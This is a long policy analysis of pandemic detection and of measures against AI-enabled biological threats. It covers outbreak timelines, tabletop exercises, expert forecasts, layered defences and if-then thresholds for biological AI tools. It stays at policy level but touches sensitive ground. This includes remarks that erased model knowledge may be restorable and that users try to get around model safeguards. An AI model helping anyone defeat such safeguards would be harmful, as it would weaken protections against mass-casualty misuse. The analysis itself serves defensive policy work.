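Most outbreaks are detected when a health worker suspects something unusual and sends a sample to a laboratory. This fails if sick people stay at home or the health worker assumes they have a common illness. Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms, such as fevers at clinics, and looks for unexpected rises without waiting for a diagnosis. Wastewater monitoring can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, because they shed traces of many pathogens into the sewers. Most laboratory tests find only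 the pathogen they are designed for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) modeled the cost and speed of three approaches that don't require knowing the pathogen in advance. In the model, environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, followed by wearable sensors and then syndromic surveillance. The first two lost their advantage when the pathogen was highly transmissible, probably because such a disease soon fills clinics anyway. Real systems may perform differently.

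After an alert, responders use rapid tests to decide whom to isolate and whose contacts to trace. Scientists can compare genomes from different patients to estimate when the outbreak began and how the cases are connected. If investigators suspect a deliberate release, they also look for signs of genetic engineering and consider them alongside intelligence and police work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to turn an existing research program on such signs into a permanent service. An outbreak with no signs of engineering could still be deliberate, since a person can also release an unmodified pathogen.

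Vaccines and treatments usually take longest to develop. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air can reduce infections in the meantime, and neither depends on identifying the pathogen exactly. Ventilation and filters remove airborne particles, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates many of the pathogens they carry. Cleaning the air would do little against Ebola, which spreads through contact with body fluids, so health workers need gloves and gowns instead.

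Much of the preparation consists of arranging contracts in advance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modeled on airlines' advance agreements to lend aircraft to the US military. They also want major hospitals to have contracts for clinical trials in place before an outbreak, so that legal negotiations don't delay the testing of new drugs.

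### Detection delays in the 2026 Ebola outbreak

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more experience with Ebola than any other country, yet the current outbreak there spread for about three months before the government declared it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid to late February | The virus probably passes from an animal to a person |
| March 30 | Fear spreads in the Mongbwalu area after a series of deaths |
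| April 24–25 | A health worker, the first known case, develops symptoms |
| May 5 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of an unknown illness with high mortality |
| May 15 | The government declares an outbreak after laboratory confirmation |
| July 24 | The first human trial of a vaccine designed for this virus begins, in Britain |
| November 4 | WHO announces that its expert groups recommend testing two such vaccines in the outbreak itself |
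| December 2 | Confirmed cases reach 12,550, with 6,209 deaths |

The CDC's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* found the February date plausible by modeling the outbreak, and WHO reached a similar date from genome sequencing. The deaths in March are less certain evidence. The symptoms matched Ebola, but allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) notes that nobody can confirm that this virus caused the deaths.

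Several ordinary failures caused the delay. Early tests looked for the more common species of Ebola virus, but this outbreak involves a rare one, Bundibugyo (Same Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). Health workers also mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention criticized the three-week gap between the first known patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, and blamed it on low suspicion among local clinicians.

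If cases double every two weeks, a ten-week delay leaves responders with 32 times as many cases when they start. The response has not caught up since. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that health teams have followed up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. Responders could not use vaccines to make up for this, because none was approved for Bundibugyo virus. The two candidates in WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) will be the first vaccines designed for Bundibugyo to be tested during an outbreak.

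Uganda had 20 confirmed cases of the same disease and ended its outbreak in August, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). This shows that health services can contain the virus without an approved vaccine. The two countries' outcomes can't be compared on skill alone, because responders in eastern Congo also faced rebel threats, strikes by unpaid health workers and a large displaced population.

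### COVID-19 and the 7-1-7 target

With COVID-19, the warning came sooner but the virus spread much more easily. People in Wuhan were falling ill by mid-December 2019, and WHO learned of the cluster on December 31. Moderna settled on its vaccine design three days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain authorized the first vaccine to have completed a large trial, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, almost eleven months after the genome was published. By April 2024 the pandemic had killed an estimated seven million people and cost more than $12 trillion, according to FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024).

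Most of those eleven months went into testing and manufacturing, so faster vaccine design alone would have saved little time. Countries could act sooner on diagnosis, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* singles out South Korea for producing tests quickly.

COVID-19 and Ebola are extreme cases, but the 7-1-7 target allows a comparison across many smaller outbreaks. It gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify public-health authorities and seven days to complete the first response. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarizes studies of more than 1,600 outbreaks, most of them in Thailand. No country met the target every time. The most common cause of delay was patients seeking care late, which better laboratories cannot fix.

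Familiarity with the disease made a large difference. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33% of outbreaks of mpox and unfamiliar hazards. The sample was only 35 outbreaks, but the pattern matches what happened in Congo. It suggests that clinicians may not quickly recognize an engineered pathogen. The true success rates are probably lower, because the data exclude outbreaks that nobody noticed.

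Governments can also use the target to see where they lose time. In a separate analysis of 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease, 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* found that countries detected 73% of them on time and reported 78% on time, and that the main failure was in the response. Modeling cited there suggests that starting vaccination on day 15, earlier than the current average, could prevent about 80% of cholera cases. Measuring performance against the target requires only dates, as Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* points out, so even a health ministry without advanced computer systems can do it.

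### What tabletop exercises found

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through the decisions they would make in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten such exercises that RAND held with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. A facilitator played the US National Security Advisor, as in the rest of the series (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Participants assessed the threat to the United States and recommended a response.

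They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. They disagreed about whether AI changes biological threats fundamentally or only makes existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their recommendations depended on their views on both questions.

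The top ranking is good evidence that officials feel they would lack timely information in a pandemic. It is much weaker evidence that surveillance deserves more money than prevention, because prevention had already failed in this scenario. Officials might have ranked intelligence first in a scenario where police discovered a plot before any release.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The 14 senior participants followed a fictional pandemic, started by a deliberate attack, through three stages as deaths rose from about 800 to 60 million. They then judged six ways of preventing the misuse of biological AI tools by their effectiveness, feasibility and burden on science. They rated controlled access highest. They thought built-in screening of a tool's outputs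 was valuable but immature, and one said that current versions "aren't very good". Nobody supported waiting to see how the risk developed.

The group included two people from Twist Bioscience, the DNA supplier, but nobody from a leading AI developer, who might have judged feasibility differently. Participants also called the scenario plausible, meaning that they saw no step that would obviously fail, but this doesn't make the event likely. The organizers chose the attack, and the death toll came from a model built for the exercise.

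Exercises are much better evidence about institutions. An earlier NTI exercise exposed gaps in how health and security officials shared information and identified the source of an outbreak. Experts at the exercise disagreed about whether the United Nations needs a permanent coordinator and how much effort should go into finding the perpetrators while the disease is still spreading.

In a discussion exercise, the facilitator can describe a hospital laboratory finding something strange in a patient's sample, then ask who is allowed to tell the police, whether privacy law permits them to share the data, and who can order travel restrictions. If two agencies each expect the other to act, that is a real problem even if an attack is very unlikely. But a discussion shows only what people believe would happen. To test the data link, the laboratory has to send a file and someone at the other end has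 to open it. The staff who would handle the file should therefore take part as well as their directors.

### Whether resilience deters attackers

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that good detection and response can also prevent attacks, which they call deterrence by resilience. Someone considering an attack will be less confident of success if the target can spot an outbreak early, treat people quickly and recover. If investigators can also trace the source, a state can't count on remaining anonymous. Each capability supports the others, since early samples help investigators and a quick diagnosis helps doctors.

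The obvious objection is that some attackers don't care what happens to them or anyone else. In Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection commissioned by NTI, Yassif, Korol and Kane point out that apocalyptic groups may want a global catastrophe. They would keep materials, equipment and expertise out of such groups' reach, and use incentives mainly to influence states.

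*Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), an article on counterterrorism, argues that even when a group's leaders cannot be persuaded, governments can still put pressure on the people and states that help them, and can reduce what an attack would achieve. This argument has some merit, because a group that wants mass death still wants its plan to work. But the group might respond to strong defenses by choosing a different weapon or a less prepared country.

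A more serious problem is that the defenses have to be good enough to deter an attacker, and advertising weak ones might even encourage an attack. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, in another essay in the NTI collection, lists five conditions for a strong enough defense: rapid surveillance, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, a drug industry that can adapt quickly, coordination across government and public cooperation. COVID-19 showed that the United States lacked them, and the later response to bird flu showed little sign of improvement. Officials said that manufacturers could produce 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days. At two doses per person, that would cover less than a fifth of Americans.

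Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warns that other countries could mistake a military biodefense program for weapons development, and favors putting a civilian health agency in charge. In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) add that detection and treatment always come after an attack, and argue for disrupting weapons programs earlier through intelligence, export controls and sanctions.

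Detection and response may also deter attacks, but that is a poor reason to choose them over prevention. Deterrence is most plausible against states, which have something to lose, and deterring them probably depends more on tracing the attacker than on treating the victims. No one can observe the attacks that were deterred, so a government should be able to justify spending on detection and response by the illness it would prevent.

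### AI in detection and response

In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its program. The commission expects AI to speed up medical research, flag unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records, and help establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. One participant in the 2025 NTI exercise suggested that AI may help attack more than defense among terrorist groups, which lack expertise, but defense more than attack among states, which already have it.

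The outbreaks show some of the limits of these expectations. Software can't flag a patient whom nobody has recorded, and even a recorded warning may not lead to a diagnosis. BEACON, an open-access surveillance network, had picked up four clusters of hemorrhagic fever in the region before the 2026 Ebola outbreak, and *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that their causes remain unresolved. More alerts will help only if someone can get there, take samples and test them. AI might do more good at the clinic, for example by suggesting a test for a rarer virus when the usual one comes back negative.

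Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in three days, so an AI model that designed it instantly would have saved only that long. Years of research on related coronaviruses had made the design easy, so AI could save far more time on a vaccine for an unfamiliar pathogen. That vaccine would still have to be tested in trials and manufactured.

### If the AI risk proves smaller than feared

Suppose a country expects ten serious outbreaks over several decades, one of them deliberate. If the deliberate one never happens, good surveillance still helps with the other nine, but synthesis screening loses most of its value. The Ebola outbreak had a natural origin, and every week of earlier warning would have helped.

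This argument doesn't apply to everything described as biodefense. BioWatch, a network of air sensors that the United States set up after the attacks of September 2001, still produced persistent false alarms after two decades, and staff had to collect its filters by hand. A reference library of engineering signatures would also be of little use if nobody released an engineered pathogen. Trained clinicians, laboratories that can test for more than the common pathogens, and staff to trace contacts would be useful in any outbreak, so they should come first. They also need steady funding. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund with automatic emergency payments, because a surveillance system has to be running before the first patient falls ill.

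## Expert rankings, forecasts and if-then thresholds

Researchers can test a screening tool on a thousand sequences, but they can't measure how many attacks a measure prevents, because attacks are too rare to count and staging one would be unethical. Governments therefore rely partly on experts to rank measures, estimate probabilities and propose thresholds at which a stronger response should begin. The experts are more reliable on which kinds of measures to combine than on the size of the risk. Most of those surveyed in early 2025 predicted that AI would match top virologists on a test years later than it did.

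### How a panel reaches a judgment

The simplest method is a workshop. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that RAND and the organization Helena held in Washington in January 2026. The 22 participants, who included AI researchers, biotechnology leaders and ethicists, worked in small teams on different parts of the problem, such as the capabilities of AI models or gaps in governance. They proposed measures and noted what each would depend on, how it might fail and what it would sacrifice. Workshops like this are good for finding problems that a lone author would miss, but less useful for setting priorities, because a team that has spent two days on one part of the problem has little reason to prefer another team's idea.

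A Delphi study is designed to limit the influence of senior or forceful people. Participants answer anonymously, see what the group thinks and then revise their answers. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, for example, combined interviews, two rounds of online surveys and two virtual workshops. Organizers who want a numerical estimate often ask for a range as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people tend to choose ranges that are too narrow.

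Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure, because people who see the group's answer tend to move toward it whether or not it is right. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Good panels are also expensive and hard to fill. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that few experts understand both AI development and the field at risk. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) adds that small organizations can't afford such studies, so they usually have to borrow results from panels that answered questions set by others.

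### RAND's seven priorities

*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) narrows a scattered set of proposals to seven priorities, which together contain twelve measures. Most earlier reports had covered only one measure or a few. The five researchers arranged the proposals by the steps someone might take to create a biological threat with AI, much as Batalis does in CSET's toolkit, and judged each by its projected feasibility and impact. RAND released the working paper in September 2025, and Dettman and colleagues published a journal version in *Biotechnology and Bioengineering* in 2026. The last column of the table compares each priority with the evidence from tests and practice.

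| Priority | What it involves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Removing information from models | Five related measures, including "unlearning", which tries to erase what a model has learned | Mixed; erased knowledge may be easy to restore |
| Filters on biological AI tools | Classifiers that check requests and outputs | Weak; software can't reliably predict what a new protein will do |
| AI agents for biosecurity | AI agents that do defensive work | Promising for related work; AI assistance made customer checks much cheaper in one study |
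| Safety bug bounties | Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in safeguards | In use at Anthropic, with no measured effect on misuse |
| Enforcing existing protections | Making sure people follow current rules on materials and equipment | Very little compliance data |
| Biosurveillance and attribution | Detecting outbreaks and tracing their source | Strong for surveillance, weaker for attribution |
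| Checks on metadata and audit logs before DNA synthesis | Examining records that accompany a design before making the DNA | Early tests of watermarks only |

Dettman and colleagues chose measures to develop, so their list isn't a guide to what a government should adopt now. Ordinary synthesis screening isn't a separate item on the list, perhaps because it already exists, although it has better evidence than most of the seven measures. Filters on biological tools make most sense for hosted tools, since anyone who downloads a tool can remove its filters.

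### What happens when people multiply scores

Many organizations rank options by scoring each for feasibility and impact and multiplying the two scores. The result can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, even though it looks like a measurement.

Multiplying feasibility scores by impact scores makes sense only if the scale has a true zero and a score of 4 means twice as much as a score of 2. Expert ratings such as "medium" and "high" don't establish either. For example, if measure A scores 9 for feasibility and 2 for impact on a scale from 1 to 10, and measure B scores 4 for both, A wins by 18 to 16. On a scale from 0 to 9, the same judgments would make every score one point lower, and B would win by 9 to 8.

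Experts may also mean different things by the same term. One may call a measure feasible because engineers know how to build it, while another calls it infeasible because no legislature would pass it. If their scores average out to "moderately feasible", the government can't tell that the obstacle is political rather than technical. "Impact" is just as ambiguous unless the panel specifies which attackers it has in mind and what it is comparing the measure with.

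A ranking also depends on how researchers group the options. Dettman and colleagues count five ways of removing information as one priority. If they had listed the five separately, there would have been eleven priorities, nearly half of them about the information AI models contain.

A shortlist is safer to use as a set of candidates than as a ranking. A panel's judgments are more useful if it defines each score in checkable terms, such as "could operate within two years with ten staff", and reports the range of answers as well as the average. If a small change in the scores would reverse the order of two measures, the panel should report them as tied.

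### Attackers to block and attackers to deter

Dettman and colleagues started from the measures, while RAND's August 2026 report, led by Steph Guerra, focuses more on who might attack. It sorts potential attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes the trade-off the analysts found. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training but mostly won't stop a state program, which has its own experts and laboratories. States are easier to deter because they have more to lose. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

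The report proposes nine measures in four classes. According to Axios, the classes are managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring people from attempting it. The first class includes tiered access to the biological datasets most vulnerable to misuse. Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data from universities than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access for commercial reasons.

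Neither approach works well against a well-funded group with an apocalyptic ideology, so detection matters most in that case. The analysts suggest pooling warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because signs that each would dismiss as noise may form a visible pattern only when combined. But an honest virologist may produce the same pattern by asking an AI model about a pathogen, ordering part of its genome and applying for a permit. A human investigator therefore still needs to find out what the work is for.

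The report covers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, or about 70 million deaths if COVID-19 killed seven million. It also concentrates on preventing a release, so it treats public-health preparedness mainly as a deterrent. A government that also worries about smaller attacks or natural outbreaks should give preparedness more weight than the report does.

Several of the measures are less effective if the United States acts alone, so other governments have some influence but can't rely on it to do all the work. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build.

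### What a second and third layer add

All these proposals rely on defense in depth, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who recommend layered defenses rarely calculate how much each layer adds. Suppose that three measures each stop half of all attempts. If their failures are independent, 50% of attempts get past the first measure, 25% also get past the second and 12.5% get past all three. If all three measures miss the same attempts, the second and third add nothing and 50% succeed. The success rate can also be below 12.5%, because two measures that each stopped a different half of the attempts would together stop them all.

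Failures are rarely independent in practice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A later study found the same pattern in AI-written programs. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the same problem for techniques meant to keep AI systems safe.

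The simple calculation can be wrong just because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that half of the 100 attempts come from novices and half from skilled groups, and that each measure stops 80% of the novices' attempts but only 20% of the skilled groups'. Each measure used alone still stops half of all attempts. But after all three, fewer than one of the novices' 50 attempts remains, compared with about 26 of the skilled groups' 50. The overall success rate is about 26%, roughly twice what the simple calculation gives.

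A fourth measure of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 21%. A different measure that stopped half of the skilled groups' attempts and none of the novices' would reduce it to about 13%. A government that already has several barriers against novices should therefore look for a measure that works against capable organizations, even if it scores lower when judged alone.

Several of the measures proposed against AI-enabled misuse depend heavily on checking whether a person belongs to a genuine institution. These include vetted access to AI models, controlled access to biological tools and customer checks at DNA suppliers. An insider or an employee of a state laboratory could pass all three with the same credentials. Disease surveillance would fail for different reasons, so adding it to these checks gives more protection than adding a fourth identity check.

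### What forecasters expected

A ranking of measures doesn't show how much risk there is to reduce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an attempt to estimate that risk. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 59% of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. It also surveyed 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it.

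| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do a demanding piece of virology | 1.25% | 1 in 80 |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |

If the risk stayed constant, 0.3% a year would amount to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. The safeguards in the last row remove nearly 90% of the AI-caused increase shown in the row above. This is the most encouraging figure in the survey, but it assumes demanding policies. The leading models would have to be proprietary and protected against users who try to get around their safeguards, and the major economies would have to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Current rules fall well short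 of that. The estimate supports adopting the whole package but doesn't show the effect of any one part.

Most of the experts thought that AI would reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, which was much too late. The Forecasting Research Institute then commissioned a comparison, which found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey.

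Taken literally, the survey implies the experts should then have raised their estimate to 1.5%. Later that year, however, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people for its study of the Active Site laboratory trial. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The new panel had different members, which may explain some of the gap between 1.5% and 0.3%. The earlier experts may also have imagined that a model good enough to pass the virology test would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. A government therefore can't take 1.5% as the current risk just because the condition has been met.

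The answers also varied widely around the median. In the later survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold difference. The low end implies one such outbreak every 20,000 years on average and the high end implies one every century, which would justify very different budgets.

The laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check the forecasts against a result. Superforecasters predicted that 8% of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 16% with it. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The virologists knew the work best but were furthest off, though with only 17 of them this may not be a general rule. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised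 it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

Forecasters in these surveys underestimated how quickly AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. These errors run in opposite directions, so raising or lowering every forecast would not correct both.

### From probabilities to deaths and dollars

Some researchers convert forecasts into expected harm. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make certain pathogens by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan attacks. In this scenario, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would lead to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion.

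These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085) and a value of roughly $8 million per life. Anyone who disagrees with either figure can redo the calculation, which is the main advantage of this approach over a score of "high". Multiplying is valid here because the quantities are probabilities and deaths. But errors multiply too, so if a calculation had five uncertain factors and each was double its true value, the answer would be 32 times the true value.

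Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the GovAI report and gave similar medians, though all their forecasts were highly uncertain. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but reviewers who have just read an estimate are likely to stay near it. The $100 billion figure is most useful as a rough check on whether a measure could be worth its cost, and is too imprecise for choosing between two measures whose estimated benefits differ by 20%.

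AI models may make forecasts like these cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard in September, on which four leading models estimate several catastrophic risks, including human-caused epidemics. In July, an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. However, that test uses questions whose answers eventually become known, and forecasts of a global catastrophe can't be checked in the same way. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, while human experts who answered a similar question gave 2%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also cites research in which models' judgments were biased toward well-represented contexts, which are unlikely to include a small country's health system.

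### If-then thresholds

An if-then threshold is an advance agreement that if a specified event happens, a specified response will follow. It lets a government prepare for a capability without predicting when it will arrive. About 25 experts discussed the idea at a Paris workshop held by RAND and NTI in February 2025. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to measurable indicators, so that governments could act even when nobody could quantify the full risk.

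Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes an if-then threshold from public health. In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to activate the government's full response by briefing the president. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. Officials compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found nothing unusual and held off. Without the agreed trigger, they might have dismissed a real emergency or committed billions of dollars to a false one.

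Panjabi argues that nobody has applied the same discipline to AI and biology, and proposes three triggers. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert. The second is an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern, or an attempt to produce one in an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the practical experience needed for dangerous work. The matching actions are independent tests before a model's release, tools for tracing AI-made designs, and wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers.

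These triggers are better than "AI has become dangerous", but two of the actions would come too late if governments waited for the trigger. Without independent tests and tracing tools, officials would probably never learn that the first two events had happened. Governments need those measures in place now, along with a further response to each trigger, such as pausing public access to the model.

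RAND published a more detailed framework for biological AI tools in December 2026. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time. They therefore identify several hazardous capabilities, describe the level at which each becomes a concern and match it with policy responses, some of which prepare for capabilities that don't yet exist. This approach suits biological tools better than the computing-power thresholds in AI laws.

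Suppose a rule requires a developer to offer a new tool only through a hosted service if an independent laboratory confirms that the tool performs a listed hazardous task more reliably than any public tool. The restriction must start within 30 days. The rule has to specify who is responsible for the test and who has the authority to declare that a tool has passed it. The hosted service has to exist already for the deadline to be realistic. The rule also needs a way to lift the restriction if better evidence shows that the first result was wrong, or if an equally capable tool has become public.

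Even a numerical threshold leaves room for judgment. GPT-6 Astra crossed either two or three of OpenAI's four thresholds for help to novices, depending on how the company counted refusals. Developers also have a reason to choose tests their products will pass, or to postpone a test whose result would cost them money. The agreement therefore has to specify how to count refusals, how often to retest and what to do with a borderline result.

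Developers can't withdraw a tool once it has been openly released, so it has to be tested before release. If it is tested only afterwards, any response has to rely on other safeguards, such as a rapid update to DNA screening software.

### Where the experts agree and where they clash

Almost all the experts favor several layers of safeguards over a single one, and want controls at the point where a design becomes physical material. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected screening and AI safeguards together to remove most of the added risk, and Dettman and colleagues prioritize enforcing protections on materials and equipment. Surveillance is on RAND's shortlist and came first in RAND's exercises with government officials.

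However, these sources share an institution and several contributors. RAND produced the shortlist, the August report and the if-then framework, and helped to run both workshops. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua is an author of the shortlist and both workshop reports, Allison Berke worked on the shortlist and the if-then framework, and Steph Guerra worked on the August report and the Washington workshop. Their conclusions may still be right, but five publications from one institution are much weaker confirmation than five independent studies would be. Their evidence was also thin for a long time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on the subject as early-stage and often speculative, and the first large laboratory trial came out only in 2026.

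The experts also tend to assume that the main danger is deliberate misuse, but GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* challenges this. AI is likely to lead to more experiments by more people, including hobbyists and researchers in poorly funded laboratories with no safety staff. Accidents are more frequent than attacks, though usually less severe. If accidents account for much of the added risk, then training, containment and inspection should rank high, yet none of RAND's seven priorities is mainly about them.

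Experts disagree more sharply about safeguards built into biological tools. Dettman and colleagues put filters for these tools among their priorities. Participants in NTI's Munich exercise preferred controlled access and considered output screening immature. Experts at the 2025 Washington roundtable thought that measures outside the AI model were the most practical to strengthen. Part of the disagreement arises because the groups answered different questions. Filters may well deserve research money now even if they aren't ready to be required by law.

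Experts also disagree about how much to invest in measures for after a release. RAND's August report concentrates on prevention. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing in the same month, devote one chapter to prevention and four to detection, attribution, response and resilience. RAND excluded most of the other subjects from the start, so the different recommendations don't necessarily mean that the two teams weighed the evidence differently.

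The most practical disagreement is about when to act. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build layered defenses before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. An if-then approach can postpone some restrictions until there is evidence that they are needed. Governments can combine the two by building the defenses now and activating certain restrictions only when a threshold is met. Surveillance systems, testing laboratories and secure hosting take years to build and restrict almost nobody, so work on them shouldn't wait for a trigger. Limits on who may use a tool burden researchers from the first day but can start quickly once the hosting exists, so a threshold should determine when they begin. Some defenses need more than four years to build, and forecasts have already been wrong by about five, so waiting for a trigger before starting construction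 would probably leave too little time.

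## What a small jurisdiction can do itself and where it relies on others

A government that hosts no leading AI developer and imports most of its synthetic DNA has little influence over how AI companies and DNA suppliers work. But it decides what its own laboratories may buy, own and do, and it runs its own health service. It has to rely on other countries for most of the technical work, such as testing AI models and verifying screening software.

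### Measures within its own control

| Measure | What the government could require | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding and purchasing | Funded laboratories buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | Privately funded laboratories |
| Laboratory licensing | Each laboratory names a person responsible for DNA orders | Work outside licensed laboratories |
| Import and registration of benchtop synthesizers | Owners register each machine and report any sale or transfer | Machines already in the country, unless their owners must register too |
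| Reporting channel | One staffed contact for suppliers, laboratories and AI developers | Anything that nobody notices |
| Public health | Clinicians report unexplained clusters of illness | The period before anyone falls ill |

Funding conditions are usually the quickest of these, because a ministry can often change the terms of a grant without a new law. Mehta and Hopkins cite a 2022 California law on gene synthesis suppliers that covers the state's two public university systems. The University of California issued purchasing guidance the following April. Although California buys far more DNA than most countries, the method doesn't depend on how much a jurisdiction buys, because the duty falls on the laboratory. It needs an exception for cases where no qualifying supplier will deliver, and a deadline of a few days for deciding whether to grant one.

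Licensing also applies to private laboratories. New Zealand already approves the containment facilities where researchers keep genetically modified organisms. Inspectors could also ask who orders DNA, from which suppliers, and whether the laboratory owns a synthesizer. A small country may have only a handful of synthesizers, so a register would be cheap. The government can't write screening software for them, but it can refuse to register a new model until a foreign authority has verified its software.

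A reporting channel costs little, and the other measures work less well without one. Zakaria and colleagues point out that a supplier in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia that screens orders without national guidance has no clear way to report a suspicious one. It can refuse the order, but the buyer can then try another supplier without any authority knowing.

### Model tests and verified screening

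A small government can read published test results for free, but developers and testers leave hazardous details out of them. NTI's report on its Munich exercise recommends that national governments set up institutes for AI safety and security whose missions include biology, and that countries share good practice through a global platform. A full institute is unrealistic for a government with few specialists, and developers have little reason to give dozens of national institutes access to unreleased models. Such a government would benefit more from having one or two officials who can understand a test report and an agreement that lets them see a larger institute's unpublished findings.

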